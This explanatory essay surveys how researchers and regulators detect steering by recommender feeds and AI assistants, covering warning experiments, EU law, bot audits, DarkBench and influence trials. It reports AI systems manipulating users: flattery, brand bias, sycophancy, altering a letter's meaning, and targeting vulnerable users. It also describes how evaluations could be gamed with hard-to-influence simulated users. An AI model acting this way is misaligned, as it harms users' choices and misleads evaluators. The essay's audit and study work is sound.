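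In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) measured what people chose as well as whether they recognized manipulation. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot whose script included ten manipulative replies, such as flattery or praise for a particular brand. One group had no help, and two were briefed on manipulative tactics beforehand. For the other two, an animated dog beside the chat barked when software detected manipulation, and a message invited them to reconsider. One of these two groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

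| Group | Manipulative replies flagged | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing with a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning, dismissable | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning, reply required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

People could flag any suspicious reply by clicking an icon, but 80% of them flagged no manipulative replies. Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often they chose what the chatbot steered them toward. In one decision, half of the people without help chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who had this warning. Yet people with the warning flagged hardly any more replies than people without help, and did not report more manipulation afterwards. So people can resist an influence better without reporting that they noticed it.

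People may also notice a tactic and still follow the recommendation. Participants flagged claims to human feelings or experiences more often than any other tactic, at 14%, but followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them. These claims are agent-like cues, and if noticing them were enough to make people careful, compliance should have been lower. The comparison is rough because each tactic came with a different decision. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate benefits from the briefings or from requiring a reply.

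The software also raised false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed on average 1.27 of the ten scripted manipulations and flagged 4.07 of the other 18 replies, so about a third of its alerts were false according to the script. If only one reply in twenty were manipulative, which might be more realistic, the same error rates would make about five in six alerts false. The software's true error rates may be slightly lower, because the chatbot sometimes departed from the script and manipulated people when it was supposed to be neutral.

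Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted only recommendations that came with manipulation, so they did not measure harm from false alarms. A user who became less willing to follow any advice would have looked better protected. The team also cites an experiment in which a faulty monitor drew people away from accurate information. To show that a warning helps people choose well, a researcher would have to include sound recommendations and check that people still follow them.

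### Telling users that a feed is partly an agent

None of these trials tested Crook's proposed notice on a feed. Smith and colleagues came closest by warning people that the system was pursuing an aim of its own. But their warnings also named each tactic and highlighted the words that carried it out, so telling people about the aim may explain little of the effect. The system was also a chatbot, which people may already have seen as something like an agent.

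The evidence on general descriptions is less encouraging. Neither the AI labels nor Midden and Ham's descriptions of their robot detectably changed how people responded. Viewers would also see Crook's notice every day, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings vary in appearance.

Crook himself notes that people attribute agency too readily, so they already often see it where there is none. A notice that made them even quicker to do so could make them suspicious of every recommender, including one that helps them find what they want. A notice would help more if it warned them when the system's aim conflicts with theirs, such as after the bedtime they have set.

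A researcher could test whether describing a feed as an agent adds anything by giving two groups the same facts in different words. One group would see the notice "This feed is trying to keep you watching", and the other would see "Clips appear in order of predicted watch time". If Crook is right, people who see the first notice should stop closer to their planned time. If the two notices work equally well, the useful part is the information about watch time.

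### Disclosure duties in European law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulation outright, but most of the rules that affect ordinary users concern disclosure. Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, providers must design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also disclose deepfakes. These duties suit a chatbot better than a ranked feed, and it isn't clear that scrolling counts as direct interaction. They also resemble the labels that Gallegos and colleagues tested, since people learn what a system is but not what it is designed to achieve.

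The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closer to what a feed's users need to know. Platforms must explain the main criteria of their recommenders in plain language and say how users can change them. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommender that is not based on profiling. Platforms must also label advertisements and say who paid for them. But a platform can put the explanation of its recommender in its terms and conditions, where viewers are unlikely to see it while using the feed.

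The European Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, ban dark patterns and list ten examples of them in an annex, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Businesses that use AI agents to conclude contracts would have to ask customers whether they want to confirm every purchase or only certain kinds. The Parliament and the Council must now discuss the proposal, as Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports, and there is no timetable for adopting it.

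For feeds, the most relevant part is a right to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Some members of the Parliament object that users would have to do this themselves. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian member Kathleen Van Brempt criticises the Commission for hiding the switch in the settings. Her group wants such features to stay off until a user agrees to them. The experiments on defaults support her, because people tend to keep a default even after someone has pointed it out. Viewers who think they stay up by choice also have no reason to look for the switch.

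Under the proposal, a judge or authority could require a company to disclose how an online practice works and how it affects consumers' behaviour, according to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal therefore does not rely only on what users notice. A company that has randomly assigned people to different versions of its feed may already know how much later one version keeps them watching, which the viewers themselves can't report.

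## Detecting steering from outside: audits and developer tests

A viewer sees only her own feed, so she can't tell when she would have stopped watching a different one. Someone who can compare many feeds may be able to measure an influence that no single user notices. Suppose a company shows ranked clips to 1,000 randomly chosen users and the newest clips first to another 1,000. If the first group stops watching at 10:50 on average and the second at 10:35, the ranking keeps people watching until about 15 minutes later, even if all of them believe they stopped when they wanted to.

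For each person i, the effect of a system is the difference between two outcomes,

effectᵢ = Yᵢ(system) − Yᵢ(alternative)

where Y is whatever the researcher measures, such as the time at which she stops. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. A company can estimate the average difference by dividing its users at random. Outsiders usually can't do that, but they can run an audit, which compares what a system shows under controlled differences in input or user. They can, for example, set up several identical accounts and treat each one differently.

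An audit can overestimate a system's influence if it doesn't account for what people would have done without the system. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of people who visit Amazon for winter gloves and click on a recommended hat. Some of them would have searched for a hat anyway. If 20 people click on the recommendation and 15 of them would have found the hat without it, the recommender caused only five visits. Similarly, the estimate that 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations does not exclude viewing that would have happened without them.

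### Accounts that copy a real viewer

Many audits use bots, which are automated accounts that watch or click according to a rule. YouTube recommended politically biased videos to bots and people who blindly followed its recommendations. Yet studies of what real people watched found that they did not, on average, watch more radical videos over time. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither kind of study shows how much bias the recommender causes, because ordinary bots have no tastes to compare with the recommendations, and viewing records leave out recommended videos that people saw but did not click on.

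Their "counterfactual bots" combine the two approaches:

1. The researchers took sequences of 120 videos from the desktop browsing records of a representative American panel. They selected 125 of these histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with mostly far-right news. Such far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the total.
2. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four.
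3. One bot then watched the remaining 60 videos in the person's history. The second always chose the top video in the sidebar, the third chose at random from the sidebar, and the fourth chose at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. A score of 0 is neutral, and scores above 0.16 count as far right.

They calculated the person's own preference as

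preference = score of the real history − score of the recommended videos

If the person's next videos average 0.15 and the recommended ones 0.05, the preference is 0.10. A negative result would mean that the recommender led the bot to videos further right than the person's.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bots that copied people. The gap was small for centrist histories and grew with the number of far-right videos. For the top sidebar video, the estimated gap was 0.029 with no far-right videos among the first 60, and it grew by about 0.003 with each one. With 40 far-right videos, the estimated gap was about 0.15, nearly the distance from neutral to far right. Another experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

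The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a person's taste changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

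### What the bots can't separate

The real histories probably reflect YouTube's recommendations as well as people's tastes, since the people in the panel were using YouTube with its recommendations. If a year of recommendations had given a man a taste for far-right videos, the bot would copy his viewing history and the formula would count that taste as his own preference. In the experiment on X, too, switching off the ranking did not undo its apparent effects. The YouTube result is good evidence about what happens when someone with a given history starts to follow recommendations blindly, but it doesn't show how that person came to have that history.

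People also choose among recommendations, which the bots don't. Suppose three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far right. A bot that picks at random will watch one of them 10% of the time, while a person looking for such videos may click on one every time. The average recommendation can therefore be moderate even when the list includes what an extreme viewer wants.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues mention other limits. They compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their histories did not include phones. YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019, so the findings don't show whether earlier claims of radicalisation were wrong. A more basic problem for the viewer who wants to be asleep by 10:30 is that a bot never gets tired or regrets watching. The audit also measured the political content of videos, so it would have missed a feed that kept people up with harmless ones.

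### Records from real users

Real users can give researchers data that bots can't. Under European data protection law, people can request the data a platform holds about them and donate it to researchers. However, TikTok's exports often contain only links and times, as Stravato Emes (2026) explains in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*. Once a link stops working, the researcher can't tell what the person saw. In audits she cites, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks. If donated links failed at the same rate, a record of 1,000 videos would lose about 200 in that time.

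A browser extension avoids this problem by saving posts as they appear on the screen. The one in the X experiment recorded each volunteer's ranked and chronological feeds. An extension can also reorder posts, as one did in the experiment on hostile posts, so researchers can turn an audit into a field experiment without the platform's help. But it works only for volunteers who install it, and it doesn't record what they see in a phone app.

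Randomised tests inside a platform give the best evidence because they include real people in ordinary use, and companies run them routinely. The short-video platform that tried a new watch-time predictor, for example, could detect that people watched more clips without watching for longer. But the company decides what to measure and what to publish. A test that records viewing time but not whether people stopped when they had planned to can't distinguish a better service from a more harmful one. Outsiders may not even know which version of the feed a company tested, as the dispute over Facebook's emergency measures showed.

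### Paired prompts for text assistants

An auditor can test a text assistant by asking the same question twice with one detail changed. To look for a preference between brands, she might describe two laptops, ask which is better, then swap only the brand names and ask again. To look for political bias, she could ask for the best case for raising a tax and the best case for cutting it, then compare the length of the answers and the number of caveats.

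Unequal answers don't prove bias, because a brand name carries information, for example about repairs, and the evidence may favour one side of a debate about a tax. Changing only the sponsor is a cleaner test, because the products and the facts stay the same. If the assistant praises whichever laptop's maker has paid for promotion, differences between the laptops can't explain it. But a sponsor's name would normally be in hidden instructions, so usually only the company that runs the assistant could do this test.

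Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different recommendations. Suppose an assistant recommends laptop A in 55% of answers when A is the sponsor and in 45% when B is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

answers to each version, where p is the average share. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that is 400 answers per version. A difference of 5 points would require 1,600.

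Personalisation multiplies the number of answers an auditor needs. To detect a 10-point difference separately for ten types of customer and 20 products, she needs 160,000 answers. She may still miss the users most vulnerable to manipulation. In the simulations where assistants learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who were vulnerable, an auditor testing 100 randomly chosen user profiles would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

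### What DarkBench counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers put to many models. For *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 660 prompts, partly with the help of language models, to elicit six kinds of behaviour they regard as dark patterns. They gave the prompts to 14 models and used three of them to judge all 9,240 answers.

| Category | What counts | Average share of answers |
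|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Replying as though the model were a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Shading the truth to agree with the user | 13% |

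These shares don't show how often the models behave this way in ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Comparisons between the models are more informative. GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of its answers to the relevant prompts, while the small model Mistral 7B showed it in 1%. Kran and colleagues suggest that brand bias may be harder to elicit from less capable models.

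The researchers took one answer per prompt and set the models to always choose the most likely next word. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it hides variation. If a model would normally promote its developer in 30% of its answers to a question, the single answer might not show it. The judges may also be biased. The one from Google's Gemini family rated Gemini's brand bias lower than the other two judges did. The researchers also tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their chat products, which is where a sponsor's name would probably appear.

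The benchmark also covers behavior that isn't steering. For example, a model that writes misinformation on request harms somebody but doesn't steer the person who asked. Sneaking is closer to steering, and resembles the investment experiment in which an assistant changed a cancellation to a suspension in a letter and most people sent it.

Two of the categories treat agent-like cues as dark patterns, since a model scores badly if it claims to be a person or offers friendship. Placani's worries about misplaced trust support that choice. But an assistant that wrote in flat, impersonal sentences would score well in both categories even if it steered people towards a sponsor. If Crook is right, people would also be less guarded with it.

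### Measuring the effect on people

A benchmark can flag an answer as persuasive but can't show whether it persuades anyone. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes the approach of her team at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. She defines influence as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. This definition again relies on comparing two outcomes, and it covers good advice as well as bad.

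Gausen lists five kinds of test, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

- checking whether a model refuses requests to influence people
- automated conversations with a simulated user
- attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour
- analysis of real conversations after release
- randomised trials with people

The first two are the most common because developers can repeat them for every new model. Their weakness is that influence also depends on the user, the setting and how long she uses the system. A simulated user is usually another language model, and how easily it is influenced may depend on its instructions. A developer could therefore make an assistant look safe by testing it on simulated users that are hard to influence. The results for simulated feeds similarly depended on the rule for changing tastes.

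The institute has therefore run trials with nearly 100,000 people. The largest, with 77,000, found that bigger models are more persuasive, and the most advanced had an effect of 12 to 16 percentage points. Additional training made small, openly available models equally persuasive, so model size alone is a poor guide to risk. In another study, 16,000 people played games in which they had an incentive to keep information from an AI. Gausen describes the systems as better than humans at extracting it. Either the players did not recognise the AI or their caution failed.

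The third study followed 3,500 people for a month. The researchers varied how much a model used relationship-building behaviour, such as mirroring users' emotions. Over the month, people came to seek out the model more but enjoyed it less. A developer that asked for ratings after one conversation would have seen only the early enjoyment. People became most attached to a model that used a moderate amount of this behaviour, so an auditor can't assume that more social cues mean more influence.

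### Getting data under Article 40

Trials like these recruit people to use a test system. To study an actual feed, researchers need the platform's data, and Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them two ways to request it. The law covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine in August 2026, so Article 40 now also applies to a text assistant.

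Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. It has applied since 2023, and platforms themselves decide whether to grant researchers' requests. X accepted only 4.7% of them, according to a Commission decision cited by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, a third of it for obstructing researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation access before the Hungarian elections. In July the Commission accepted new commitments from X, including free access through its data interface and permission to collect public posts automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warns that only new applications will show whether X keeps these commitments.

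Public data also leaves out some of what people saw. Stravato Emes cites analyses in which the interfaces for researchers omitted about half of the content on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed.

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, and researchers have been able to apply since October 2025. Most applications go to Ireland's media regulator because most large platforms have their EU base there. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request. The law firm Matheson explains in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the platform can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation before anyone sees any data.

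In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their application to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the first possible day. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven points. They had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal case that needs their university's lawyers and security staff.

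Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September they had still approved none, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

According to a Commission official cited in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, vetted researchers can apply for records of what individual users saw and for the results of platforms' own tests of their algorithms. Such tests could include randomised groups, which would help show how a ranking affected users. But researchers have to request data they have never seen, and Weller considers the catalogues that platforms must publish superficial. The platforms also prepare the data themselves, so the official recommends checking it against other sources,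 such as advertising registers and court documents.

The Commission can act without waiting for outside researchers. On 6 November 2026 it accused TikTok of failing to stop its feed from drawing users into repeated videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Bots could test the claim that the feed shows users more of whatever they interact with, but not whether the repetition harms them. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission says it did not analyse them properly. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still contest them.
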